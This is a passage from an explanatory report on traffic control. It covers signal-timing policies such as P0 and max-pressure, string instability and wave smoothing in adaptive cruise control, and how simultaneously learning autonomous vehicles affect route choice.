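The process ends with all the traffic and all the green time on the narrow road. The network could have carried 60 cars a minute on the wide road, but now it carries 30. If 40 cars arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute without limit, even though each retiming reduced delay for the traffic the signal had measured. Smith notes that the argument hardly depends on how quickly drivers and signals adjust. A real signal would probably guarantee the wide road a minimum green time, but if that were a tenth of the total, the junction would still pass only 33 cars a minute.

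Equisaturation, another common rule, sets green times so that traffic uses the same share of the available capacity on every approach. Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, applied it to two identical routes that meet at a signal. There the rule gives each road a share of the green equal to its share of the traffic. A road that attracts more cars becomes slower to drive along, but the wait at its signal gets shorter. An even split of traffic is stable only if

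T < s − 4B / (A × s)

where T is total traffic in cars per minute, s is the discharge rate of each road on a continuous green, A is the driving time that each additional car per minute adds, and B is 0.45, a constant from Webster's delay formula. With s = 30 and A = 0.01 minutes, the limit is 24 cars a minute. At 20 cars a minute, a small imbalance corrects itself, but once one road has more than about 82 percent of the traffic, it goes on to attract the rest. Above 24 cars a minute, any imbalance grows. The network loses no capacity, because either road could carry all the traffic on a full green. But small chance events decide which road fills up, so the city cannot plan for it.

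### Smith's P0 policy

Smith's remedy, a rule he called P0, also uses only measurements from the junction. For two approaches, it sets the green times so that

s₁ × d₁ = s₂ × d₂

where s is the rate at which an approach discharges cars on a continuous green and d is the average delay per car at the signal. If one side has a higher product, the signal shifts green time toward it.

A signal that minimizes delay counts each road's waiting cars, so a road that drivers have abandoned has little influence on the timing. P0 instead multiplies delay by the number of cars the road could send through the signal. A wide road can therefore keep its green time even when few drivers use it, which gives drivers who left a reason to return.

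In the example, the wide road discharges twice as many cars as the narrow one, so P0 keeps the delay on the narrow road twice as long. Drivers use both routes only if the narrow road's delay is exactly two minutes longer, so the delays must be four minutes on the narrow road and two on the wide one. When 40 cars arrive each minute, P0 can give the narrow road two thirds of the green, and each road then passes 20 cars a minute. As demand grows, traffic and green time shift to the wide road, until it carries all 60 cars a minute that the network can handle.

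*Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) extends this result to general networks in a model without explicit queues. If a network can carry the demand to begin with, drivers and P0 signals can keep adjusting from day to day without pushing any road past capacity.

The same paper shows that max-pressure control, which uses queues instead of delays, can fail when drivers choose their routes. In its example, four routes meet at a signal. During green, the quickest route discharges two cars a second. The three slower routes discharge one car a second each and have green at the same time. The quickest route must have at least 3/7 of the green time, as a town might require for its main shopping street. The junction can pass up to 2 × 3/7 + 3 × 4/7 = 18/7, or about 2.57, cars a second. Suppose 2.3 cars arrive each second.

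At a user equilibrium, the quickest route must have the longest wait, b, to offset its shorter driving time. A road's queue equals its wait multiplied by the rate at which cars leave, and max-pressure multiplies that queue by the road's discharge rate to get its pressure. If the quickest road has a share g of the green, its queue is 2gb and its pressure is 4gb. Since g is at least 3/7, that pressure is at least 12b/7. Waits on the other roads are shorter than b, so their combined pressure is less than 3(1 − g)b, which is at most 12b/7. The quickest road therefore always has a higher pressure than the others combined and keeps gaining green time. But even a permanent green would let only two cars a second through, so its queue grows without limit.

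P0 uses the waits directly, so a road's share of the green doesn't inflate its score. P0 can balance the two sides by giving the quickest road 70 percent of the green, which lets all 2.3 cars a second through. The example uses a smoothed version of max-pressure and depends on the minimum green time. It doesn't contradict max-pressure's throughput guarantee, because that guarantee assumes fixed turning shares.

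### Where P0 falls short

P0 protects capacity, but it can leave drivers with longer trips than necessary. In *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (2025), Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues, including Smith, studied a similar pair of routes over a wide range of demand. Near capacity, P0 moved drivers to the wide road as intended, but at moderate demand the same traffic could settle into more than one stable pattern, with different total travel times.

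With Webster's delay formula, the pattern of route choices depended on whether demand was rising or falling. As demand rose, drivers stayed on the short route and had the lower total travel time. After a peak, they stayed on the longer route because it still had most of the green time, and the signal kept the green time there because they were still using it. They returned to the short route only when demand fell further. The result depends on the delay formula. One common alternative gave a single pattern at every level of demand with one set of parameters but several patterns with another.

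Wong, Tong and colleagues (1999) report a less favourable result in *On the Effectiveness of Various Signal-Controlled Policies for Equilibrium Traffic Signal Settings*. They compared four signal-control policies on a network with seven roads and two signals, and calculated how far demand could grow before any approach exceeded 90 percent of its capacity. The table gives their results at a middle level of demand.

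| Policy | Total travel time, relative to the lowest | Room for extra demand |
|---|---|---|
| Central plan that maximizes spare capacity | 1.000 | +18.5% |
| Equisaturation | 1.006 | +15.4% |
| Local delay minimization | 1.003 | +13.3% |
| P0 | 1.008 | −9.4% |

Travel times were almost the same, but under P0 the network was already past its limit. The test put P0 at a disadvantage in two ways, though. Wong and colleagues kept the green times of the three local policies fixed as they increased demand, whereas a P0 signal would have adjusted its green times. All roads also had the same discharge rate, so P0 only equalized delays and had no wide road to protect.

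Tests on realistic networks came late. Cantelmo, Viti and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic assessment of local & global signal control policies*, compared P0 and equisaturation with network-wide policies in simulations that included spillback. Cantelmo, Viti and Rinaldi (2016), in *A network-wide assessment of local signal control policies' performance in practical implementations*, remarked that researchers had made little effort to evaluate such local rules in real-life scenarios, although P0 was by then more than 35 years old. They tested both rules on a network of realistic size and used the resulting green times as starting points for a central optimization of throughput.

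The most serious limitation of P0 is the space its queues occupy, because it steers drivers by making them wait. In the example with 40 cars a minute, 20 cars a minute take the narrow road and each waits four minutes, so 80 cars are waiting there at any time. At seven metres per car, the queue is more than half a kilometre long. If it reaches back past the point where the two routes divide, it also blocks drivers who want to take the wide road.

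*Dynamical queueing, dynamical route choice, responsive traffic control and control systems* (Smith, Iryo and colleagues, 2018) presents a case in which queues block back in this way. Under P0, the network had no workable equilibrium and queues grew without limit. Replacing delays with prices did produce an equilibrium, because a charge takes up no road space. Longer roads do not necessarily solve the problem. *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail* (Smith, Viti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which P0 does not achieve the network's full capacity even though every road has room for a very long queue.

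A different failure occurs when demand exceeds what the network can carry under any signal timing. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* describes two simple networks in which smoothed versions of the P0 and max-pressure rules let fewer cars through as demand rises further. The paper proposes modifying both rules, but supports the change with only small examples.

### Choosing timings with the drivers' response in mind

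An engineer who could predict how drivers would respond might do better than P0. With 40 cars a minute in the two-route example, P0 leads to a four-minute wait on the narrow road. If the engineer kept that road's signal red instead, all drivers would take the wide road, which can carry 60 cars a minute, and would have almost no wait. The wide road takes two minutes longer to drive, but trips would be two minutes shorter than under P0. Researchers call this anticipatory control because it sets green times for the traffic that will exist after drivers react.

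The usual alternative is to optimize the signals for current traffic, wait for drivers to adjust, and repeat. Maher and Akçelik (1975) concluded in *The re-distributional Effects of an area Traffic Control Policy* that continual optimization can gradually make a network perform worse. In *The myth of traffic-responsive signal control*, Evers and Proost (2015) cite numerical examples by Gershwin and Tan (1978) and Dickson (1981) in which the alternating procedure reached a worse solution than an optimization that included the drivers' response. These examples show that the procedure can be inefficient, but not that it degrades the network, because it may still have improved on the original timings.

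Evers and Proost explain the difference with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Under anticipatory control, the traffic authority leads and drivers follow, whereas under responsive control, drivers choose their routes first and the authority sets the signals to suit them. An authority that leads can always choose the signal timing that responsive control would have reached, so it never does worse if it predicts drivers' responses correctly.

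The model has two routes that meet at a signal. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes when empty and 10.5 when everyone uses it, the other always takes 10.8, and the signal has a two-minute cycle. To minimize current delay, the signal gives each route green time in proportion to its traffic. If more than about 13 percent of drivers start on the first route, its green time increases and attracts more drivers, until everyone uses it and the trip takes 10.5 minutes. If fewer start there, everyone ends up on the slower route, and the trip takes 10.8 minutes. Nobody can then switch to the faster route, because its signal stays red while it is empty. An authority that anticipated how drivers would respond would give the faster route the green.

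The loss in this example is only 18 seconds per trip, and the model omits much of what makes responsive signals useful. Demand never changes, queues always clear during the green, and no other traffic uses the junction. Evers and Proost acknowledge that random variation in demand could reduce the advantage of anticipatory control. Their claim that anticipatory control performs better therefore applies to steady traffic whose response the authority can predict. If drivers have no choice of route, the two approaches give the same result.

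*Effects of Anticipatory Control with Multiple User Classes* (Taale and van Zuylen, 2003) adds a benchmark in which a single authority sets both the signals and everyone's route. No city has that much control, but the benchmark shows the best achievable result. The paper's anticipatory controller searches for good signal timings by simulating how drivers would respond to each candidate plan. To save computing time, it simulates only one day ahead, although real drivers may take many days to settle on their routes.

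### Retiming that changes its own data

Drivers' responses are hard to predict, and in 2009 Smith wrote that no reliable automatic procedure could find signal changes certain to benefit a network once drivers had reacted. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a data problem. An engineer bases a timing plan on past traffic data, but the plan changes where people drive and whether they drive at all, so the data no longer describe the traffic the plan has to serve. Machine-learning researchers call predictions and decisions that have this effect performative.

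A plan is performatively stable if it is the best one for the traffic it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other plan would give a better result once traffic adjusted to that other plan. In Evers and Proost's model, a permanent green for the slower route is stable when all drivers use that route, but it isn't optimal.

A small change in green times affects the long-run result in two ways. The first is its effect if the number of trips stays at today's level, including any changes of route during the day. The second comes from people who start or stop driving because travel times have changed. Jiang and colleagues, who aim only for stability, estimate the first effect with a traffic simulator and leave out the second, because the city doesn't know how demand will respond.

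Each day, the method estimates current demand, simulates 50 small random variations of the timing plan and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that seems to help. The next day's traffic shows how people responded. The method aims to maximize the benefit of completed trips minus the value of the time they take, because minimizing delay alone would favor a plan that discouraged people from driving.

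Jiang and colleagues tested the method for 60 simulated days on a model of downtown Denver, where it controlled 28 of 39 signals. Simulated drivers could change route every minute, and the number of trips depended on recent travel times. Other runs used Webster's method or a program that searched for the best complete plan for current demand. To compare the plans fairly, the researchers tested the day-50 plan from each run on the same three levels of traffic.

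| Plan in use on day 50 | Average wait per trip, initial traffic (seconds) | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 248.7 | 237.1 | 339.8 |
| Webster's method, once | 228.5 | 214.5 | 291.1 |
| Webster's method, every day | 230.1 | 205.7 | 271.6 |
| Webster's method, every day with damped changes | 219.3 | 203.4 | 282.6 |
| Search for the best plan, once | 225.4 | 207.5 | 272.1 |
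| Search for the best plan, every 15 days | 223.7 | 195.6 | 284.6 |
| Gradual method | 218.8 | 184.4 | 263.5 |

The gradual method had the shortest waits at all three levels, although its lead over damped Webster retiming was only half a second with the initial traffic. It also kept the timing plan and demand steadier from day to day. It still did well when its demand estimates had errors of 5 or 10 percent and the drivers in its simulator chose routes differently from drivers on the simulated streets.

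Retiming the signals daily with Webster's method produced shorter waits than the original plan at every level of traffic, even though the method ignores drivers' responses. The original plan left plenty of room for improvement because it mostly divided green time equally. But during the 60 days, when each plan operated in the traffic it had produced, running the search program every 15 days gave worse and less stable results than running it once.

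Jiang and colleagues used Denver's real streets but simulated the drivers' behaviour, with a formula to set how many people would stop driving when trips became slower. They haven't tested the method on a city's actual drivers.

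## Automated car-following and stop-and-go waves

Traffic can also break down where there are no signals and only one route. On a crowded highway, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and some distance back the cars stop. This stop-and-go wave moves backward along the road as new cars join it from behind and the cars at its front drive off. Human drivers create these waves even when there are no automated cars on the road.

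Many cars now have adaptive cruise control, which works the accelerator and brake to keep a set gap to the car ahead. In most tests since 2001, commercial systems have amplified stop-and-go waves, though researchers once expected them to calm traffic. *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021) cites a claim from 2001 that driver-assistance systems in only 20 percent of vehicles could almost eliminate congestion.

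### How a comfortable gap amplifies braking

A simple controller for following another car is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − minimum gap − τ × speed) + k₂ × (rate of change of gap)

The time gap τ is the number of seconds the car should stay behind the one ahead, on top of a minimum distance. The gain k₁ determines how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and k₂ determines how strongly it responds when the gap is closing or opening. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula, with a sensor delay added, to model cars on the market. The formula has no term for the car behind, so any extra braking by that car is an externality.

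Suppose k₁ is 0.1, k₂ is 0.2 and τ is 1.2 seconds. Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, when the leader suddenly slows to 27 and stays there. The follower's target gap shrinks by 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 metres, but the actual gap keeps shrinking until the follower has slowed to the leader's speed. If the follower responded only to the rate of change of the gap, the gap would shrink by 3/0.2 = 15 metres before the speeds matched. Correcting for the gap makes the follower brake sooner, but it still ends up too close and has to drop below 27 to open the gap again. Nine seconds after the leader slowed, the follower reaches its lowest speed, about 26.4 metres per second. Its speed has dropped by 3.6 metres per second, compared with the leader's 3, and the next car's speed drops even more.

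With k₂ = 0.4 and τ = 2.5, the target gap shrinks by 7.5 metres, and the actual gap also shrinks by 3/0.4 = 7.5 metres while the follower slows. The follower's speed falls smoothly to 27 without dropping below it.

String stability is the property that a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back along a line of vehicles. To find out when a line has it, let the leader's speed swing up and down at a frequency ω. The formula then gives the size of the follower's swing relative to the leader's. Squared, this ratio is

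(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁τ + k₂)²ω²)

The swing shrinks if the ratio is below 1. Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides turns this into

ω² + k₁ × (k₁τ² + 2k₂τ − 2) > 0

Rapid swings have a large ω² and shrink easily. Long waves have an ω close to zero, so the condition for them not to grow is

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

In the example with the short time gap, the left side is 0.144 + 0.48, or 0.62, so the line is unstable. Any swing that takes longer than about 17 seconds grows. A swing of about 25 seconds grows by 27 percent at each car, so it is five times as large after seven cars. With the longer gap and stronger response, the left side is 0.625 + 2, or 2.63, and swings of every duration shrink.

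A car that kept the same distance at every speed would have τ = 0, so the left side would be zero and no choice of gains could make the line of cars stable. Gunter and colleagues note that cars can get around this by communicating with one another, but that no commercial model offered this at the time.

### The cost in road capacity

A longer gap reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. At 30 metres per second, each car needs 30τ metres of road plus about 7 metres for its own length and the minimum gap, so one lane can carry 3,600 × 30 / (7 + 30τ) cars an hour. The table shows this capacity for several controllers, all with k₁ = 0.1.

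| Time gap τ, seconds | k₂ | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ | Long waves | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.62 | Grow | 2,510 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.10 | Grow | 2,510 |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.00 | Neither grow nor shrink | 1,610 |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.63 | Grow | 1,320 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.63 | Shrink | 1,320 |

Moving from the unstable line at the top of the table to the stable one at the bottom reduces the lane's capacity by almost half. In theory, a designer could avoid this loss by keeping the short gap and raising k₂ to 0.8, which brings the left side to 2.06. But sensors and filters add delay, and for long waves a delay has roughly the same effect as shortening τ by the same amount. A delay of half a second would be enough to make that controller unstable again. Gunter and colleagues estimated delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds for commercial cars.

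The capacity figures assume that nobody brakes. An unstable line can lose part of its advantage as soon as somebody does.

### Tests of cars on the market

Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers more than 1,200 miles in total. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car through a planned series of speeds. The researchers fitted their model to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings, and all fourteen fits were string unstable. With their fitted values, the left side of the condition for long waves is between 0.30 and 0.89, even before counting the delay.

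They then lined up seven identical sedans behind a lead car at 50 mph, all on the shortest setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each sedan braked harder than the one in front. The last one slowed to below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The fitted model had predicted a low of about 33 mph, so it understated the instability.

Unstable systems differ a good deal. In simulations of the same slowdown, lines of one SUV model on the shortest setting failed once they had more than four cars, while one hybrid hatchback could follow in lines of up to 15 cars. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable but still damped some disturbances in lines of moderate length. This is consistent with the formula, in which short swings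 can shrink while long ones grow.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a broader test in Hungary in October 2019. Ciuffo and colleagues lined up ten cars from seven brands, including electric, hybrid and petrol models. On a nearly flat circular track, a robotic lead car held 30 or 40 km/h, braked sharply and sped up again. On a course with hills and bends, the lead car tried to hold a constant speed.

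On the flat track, the result depended on the gap setting. With short gaps, a disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. With medium gaps it stayed about the same size, and with long gaps it shrank to nearly half. This held for different orders of cars, so one bad car model can't explain it. Electric cars were no more stable than the others, although the researchers had thought faster motors might help.

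On the hilly course, lines of cars were unstable at every setting, though less so with long gaps. Instability was worst where the road changed from downhill to uphill. In one run with short gaps, the first following car slowed to 26 km/h there and the last to almost 10 km/h, although the lead car had barely changed speed. The slope disturbed each car directly, and each also had to respond to the car ahead. One model, a Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp disturbances in all conditions, but Ciuffo and colleagues caution that its place in the line may have influenced this.

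The flat-track tests also show that instability reduces capacity. After the lead car braked from 40 to 20 km/h, the short-gap line carried 407 fewer cars an hour while speeding up again than it had while slowing down. The loss was 106 with medium gaps and 4 with long ones. Before the disturbance, only the short-gap line matched the roughly 2,000 cars an hour that human drivers achieve. Afterwards, it carried about as many as the medium-gap line. Long gaps prevented almost all of the loss but gave the lowest flow throughout.

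String instability alone doesn't prove that these systems degrade traffic, because human drivers amplify waves too. Gunter and colleagues did not compare their cars with human drivers, and they say commercial systems might still do better. Ciuffo and colleagues tested lines of human drivers on the hilly course and calculated how much more energy the five cars behind the first needed, on average, to move.

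| Line of cars | Extra energy at 30 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 13.6% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Cruise control, long gaps | 9.6% | 21.9% | 2.4% |
| Cruise control, short gaps | 28.9% | 29.2% | 24.0% |

With short gaps, cruise control increased energy use more than human drivers did, which is degradation by this measure. With long gaps, it increased energy use less than human drivers did at two of the three speeds. The organizers helped the human drivers by warning them by radio of possible dangers ahead, and the results for the different lines overlap. But Ciuffo and colleagues also cite earlier tests on public motorways in which four cars used more energy under cruise control than with human drivers.

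Short gaps also made driving less safe towards the back of the line. On the hilly course, some cars would have collided within 1.5 seconds if they had kept the same speeds. Nobody crashed, but drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times.

The pattern is similar on public roads. In *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied a line of seven cars from four makes on a trip of almost 500 km. The cars could control their own speed and steering under a driver's supervision. The line became unstable when all seven used adaptive cruise control.

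The cars in the Hungarian and American tests date from model years 2016 to 2019. Newer software may behave differently, though there is little sign yet that it does. In *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024) warn that current systems may not even meet a simpler standard of stability for a line of cars. The review *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still cites the test of seven 2018 models.

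### One smoothing car on a ring road

Other researchers have built controllers to dampen stop-and-go waves. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated a Japanese experiment in which about 20 people drove around a circle and produced waves without any bottleneck or lane change. The new track was 260 metres around and held 21 or 22 cars. The researchers told the drivers to follow safely but to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would deliberately smooth the traffic. In one car, a person steered while a computer could control the speed.

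After a wave had formed, that car began to drive at a steady speed close to the traffic's average. A car driven this way lets the gap ahead grow when the leader speeds up and shrink when the leader slows down, so it covers the same distance as the others with less braking and accelerating.

In experiment A, an observer gave the program a target speed. In experiment B, a trained human driver tried to do the same without the program. In experiment C, the program estimated the average speed from the car's own past speeds. The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period under control.

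| | A: program, target from outside | B: trained driver | C: program, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed, m/s | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel, litres per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking, events per car per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Flow, cars per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

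These measurements come from a camera at the centre of the track and fuel loggers in the cars. The results depended heavily on the controlled car's target speed. In experiment A, 7.5 metres per second almost exactly matched the traffic's average speed and gave the best result. At 6.5, the flow was slightly lower than during the original wave. At 8, the controlled car kept catching up with the traffic and had to slow down, and a wave returned.

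Picking the best period makes the results for experiments A and B look better, since the researchers tried several speeds. Experiment C had only one controlled period, in which a second wave formed before the program damped it. Flow fell slightly and stayed well below the 2,160 cars an hour recorded before the first wave, when traffic was smooth. A ring also keeps the number of cars fixed, and nobody can change lanes into the gap a smoothing car leaves.

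### A hundred cars near Nashville

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES project tested the idea with 100 specially equipped cars on Interstate 24, a busy highway near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The Department of Energy, which helped fund the project, lists the project's aim as smoothing stop-and-go traffic enough to cut energy use by at least 10 percent. CIRCLES's *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* adds a second aim, to get more traffic through bottlenecks.

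*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the two-layer control system. A central planner combined live traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller in each car, using the car's own sensors, then overrode the standard cruise control. The team tried several kinds of controller, some that followed explicit formulas and others that were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

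*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed measurements, which cover a single Toyota RAV4 during the morning rush on 16 November. The team expected its cars to make up only 1 to 3 percent of the traffic on the four-lane road. Along the road, 276 cameras recorded the paths of the surrounding vehicles.

The RAV4's controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first ensured the car could stop even if the leader braked as hard as possible. The second moved the car's speed toward a target set by the central planner or, without a connection, by the leader's average speed over roughly the length of one wave. The third was based on a prediction of the leader's braking, so that the car could slow early and gently.

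In one wave, the speed variance was 19.6 among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind it, a reduction of 52 percent. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. Over the 1,000 metres behind it, the variance was 22 percent lower than ahead, and over 1,400 metres it was 5 percent higher.

The cameras also showed the wave continuing in another lane that had no test car nearby, which makes it less likely that the wave was dying out on its own. Still, this result comes from one car in one wave, and nobody could rerun the same traffic without the car. Hayat and colleagues measured variation in speed and expected smoother traffic to save fuel, but they did not report fuel use or travel times for the surrounding cars.

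The test also showed that a smoothing car could become an obstacle. Its radar sometimes lost the car ahead. If the controller then assumed too low a speed for the traffic, the smoothing car could fall so far behind that its radar would never detect the car ahead again. To prevent this, the team let the assumed gap grow gradually, so that the smoothing car would speed up until its radar detected the car ahead.

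*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team developed the learned controllers in simulation before putting them on the road. In one-lane simulations that replayed recorded traffic from Interstate 24, learned controllers in 4 percent of cars saved more than 15 percent of fuel where there were many waves, but the simulations left out drivers who would cut in. For the field test, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars. The savings for all traffic on the highway would depend on how many cars were close enough to benefit.

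Field work has continued since. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) grew out of further experiments in the autumn of 2025.

### Why the objective matters more than the automation

Smoothing cars and commercial cars use similar equipment. The RAV4 near Nashville, for example, used measurements from its standard cruise-control sensors. They differ mainly in their objective. A commercial system is designed to restore a set gap, so it passes on the leader's speed changes and often amplifies them. A smoothing controller is designed to hold a steady speed and let the gap vary within safe limits, so the gap absorbs those changes.

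Experiment B on the ring road is the clearest evidence for this, because it involved no automated speed control. A human driver with the smoothing objective halved the variation in speed, and the wave came back when that driver returned to closing gaps like everyone else. In the commercial tests, automated cars with a different objective made waves grow.

Ciuffo and colleagues' results suggest the same, since changing only the gap setting made the same cars either amplify or damp a disturbance on the flat track. On the hilly course, they set one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line to long gaps. The whole line then used 6 to 10 percent less energy, and the cars behind the changed ones used 8 to 22 percent less. At higher speeds, this mixed line also carried the most traffic when cars sped up again, although this may depend on the shape of the course.

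The best ring-road result needed a target speed from an outside observer, and the program that worked without one did less well. Hills made even lines of cars with long following gaps unstable. Smooth traffic is only a proxy for the system objective of short trips, as the small loss of flow in experiment C shows.

Carmakers have had little reason to adopt a different objective. Regulators treat adaptive cruise control as a comfort feature that the driver supervises, so they have not required it to damp waves. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the first United Nations regulation for automated driving, adopted in 2020, does not require string stability either. The regulation sets a minimum time gap, but that minimum is close to the gaps they had measured in their test cars.

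## When many controllers learn at the same time

A cruise control or a max-pressure signal follows a rule that its designers wrote and that stays the same while the system runs. In reinforcement learning, which produced some of the wave-smoothing controllers near Nashville, a program learns its own rule from the reward, a score it receives for its actions.

For a car that makes the same trip every day, the reward can be the trip time with a minus sign. A basic learner keeps an estimate of the time each route takes and updates it after every trip:

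new estimate = old estimate + α × (today's time − old estimate)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how much each day's travel time changes the estimate. The car usually takes the route with the lowest estimate but occasionally tries another to keep its estimates current. If travel times vary only by chance and α is small, the estimates settle near the true averages and the car ends up on the faster route.

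Learning routes from measured travel times can fail when other cars are learning too. Suppose a short road must give way to a longer one where they merge. The short road takes 50 seconds if everyone uses it, but 80 seconds if half the cars come from the longer road, which always takes 65. A single learner among drivers who all use the short road measures 50 and 65 seconds and stays on the short road. If all the drivers are learners and start by choosing at random, they measure 80 and 65 instead, so the longer road looks better. Their estimates are right for that day's traffic, but everyone would be faster if they all took the short road. This problem, in which an agent's environment keeps changing because other agents are learning too, is called non-stationarity.

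In independent learning, each agent ignores this problem and treats the others as part of its surroundings. Central control avoids it by having one program choose for every agent, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten cars with two routes each have 1,024 joint choices, and 21 junctions with four signal settings each have more than four trillion. Centralized training with decentralized action is a compromise. During training, a shared component uses information from all the agents to evaluate their choices, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. For cars, the shared information may include where people are going.

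### Ten learners among 22 drivers

Psarou and colleagues tested independent learning and centralized training on a network like the one above, where drivers on a short route must give way to those on a slightly longer one. The network has two user equilibria. If all 22 drivers take the short route, nobody has to give way and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds, which is also the system optimum. If they all take the longer route, the average trip takes 65.9 seconds, but no driver gains by switching alone, because that driver would have to wait for a gap in the traffic.

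Once the human drivers had settled into one of these patterns, the researchers replaced ten of them with learning vehicles, which differed from the human drivers only in how they chose a route. Each vehicle had access to its departure time and the number of earlier vehicles that had taken each route. The other 12 drivers kept to their routes, except in a variant where they could adapt. After about 8,000 simulated days of training, the researchers measured average trip times.

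| Average trip for all 22 drivers, seconds | Everyone starts on the short route | Everyone starts on the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the learners | 53.1 | 65.9 |
| MAPPO | 54.0 | 65.9 |
| IPPO | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Five other algorithms | 67.0–71.8 | 68.5–71.3 |
| MAPPO, humans adapt | 72.3 | 67.4 |
| IPPO, humans adapt | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Five others, humans adapt | 65.6–72.2 | 70.7–72.7 |

IPPO is an independent learner, and MAPPO is a version of it with centralized training. Both started on the short route and eventually returned to it, though the averages suggest that not every run had fully settled. The other five algorithms were still choosing almost at random after 8,000 days. They made traffic slower than if everyone had taken the longer route, because vehicles on the short route kept having to give way.

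All seven results from the better starting point show degradation. The vehicles lost time because they were learning at the same time, and selfishness can't explain the loss. With everyone on the short route, no vehicle could save time by leaving it, so a selfish vehicle that knew the travel times would have stayed.

When only one vehicle was learning, every algorithm tested quickly found the short route, and the vehicle's experiments barely affected the human drivers. Failures began with three to five learners, depending on the algorithm. Only two algorithms succeeded with ten learners, and they needed about 6,000 simulated days (more than 16 years of daily trips) from the better starting point and about 1,000 from the worse one.

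Over the whole run, the average human driver lost about 12 hours (5 to 6 seconds a trip) with IPPO or MAPPO and 33 to 36 hours (about 15 seconds a trip) with the other algorithms. Fifteen seconds is more than a quarter of the original travel time, though few people would notice such a delay on one trip.

Centralized training did not determine which algorithms succeeded. QMIX and VDN both used it and failed, and Psarou and colleagues suggest that they failed because they were built for teams with a common goal. Another possible reason is that all five unsuccessful algorithms learned from stored records of past trips, made when the other vehicles behaved differently. IPPO and MAPPO use only recent trips and limit how much each update can change a vehicle's behaviour.

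The two successful algorithms did worse in the variant with adapting humans. Each human driver could switch routes with a probability of 10 percent, and traffic drifted from the better equilibrium to the worse one. This switching rule is a crude model of how people respond to delays. The researchers report no run in which humans switched this way without learners, so some of the added delay may come from the switching itself.

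More centralization did not reliably help either. When they started from the short route, centralized versions of IPPO and MAPPO ended with an average of 75.2 seconds, the worst result. The learning vehicles averaged 64.7 seconds and the human drivers 83.9.

### Would real roads suffer in the same way?

The strongest objection is that a company could train its vehicles in a simulator, where bad days delay no one. Psarou and colleagues reply that simulators model route choice too roughly for this, so some training would have to happen on live roads. Their own simulation has only two routes, while a real network can offer an enormous number.

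Rather than put thousands of untrained vehicles on the road at once, a company could start with vehicles that copy human choices and let only a few experiment at a time, since single learners did no harm. The experiment doesn't test such a rollout. Its network also makes coordination unusually important, because a few vehicles on the priority road can delay everyone on the other. Psarou and colleagues found similar layouts in cities around the world, but drivers there usually have other routes.

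The failure also depends on what the vehicles try to maximize. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) used the same two routes and added a penalty to each vehicle's reward for the delay it caused others. With fully repeatable traffic, selfish learners averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. With the penalty, the learners averaged 57 to 59 seconds and the humans 51 to 52. The best pattern was the same for selfish and considerate vehicles, so the penalty mainly helped the vehicles find it.

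Selfish learners have also done well on a city network. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) replaced a third of drivers with learning vehicles, which cut their own travel times by up to 5 percent. The effect on human drivers varied with the vehicles' goals.

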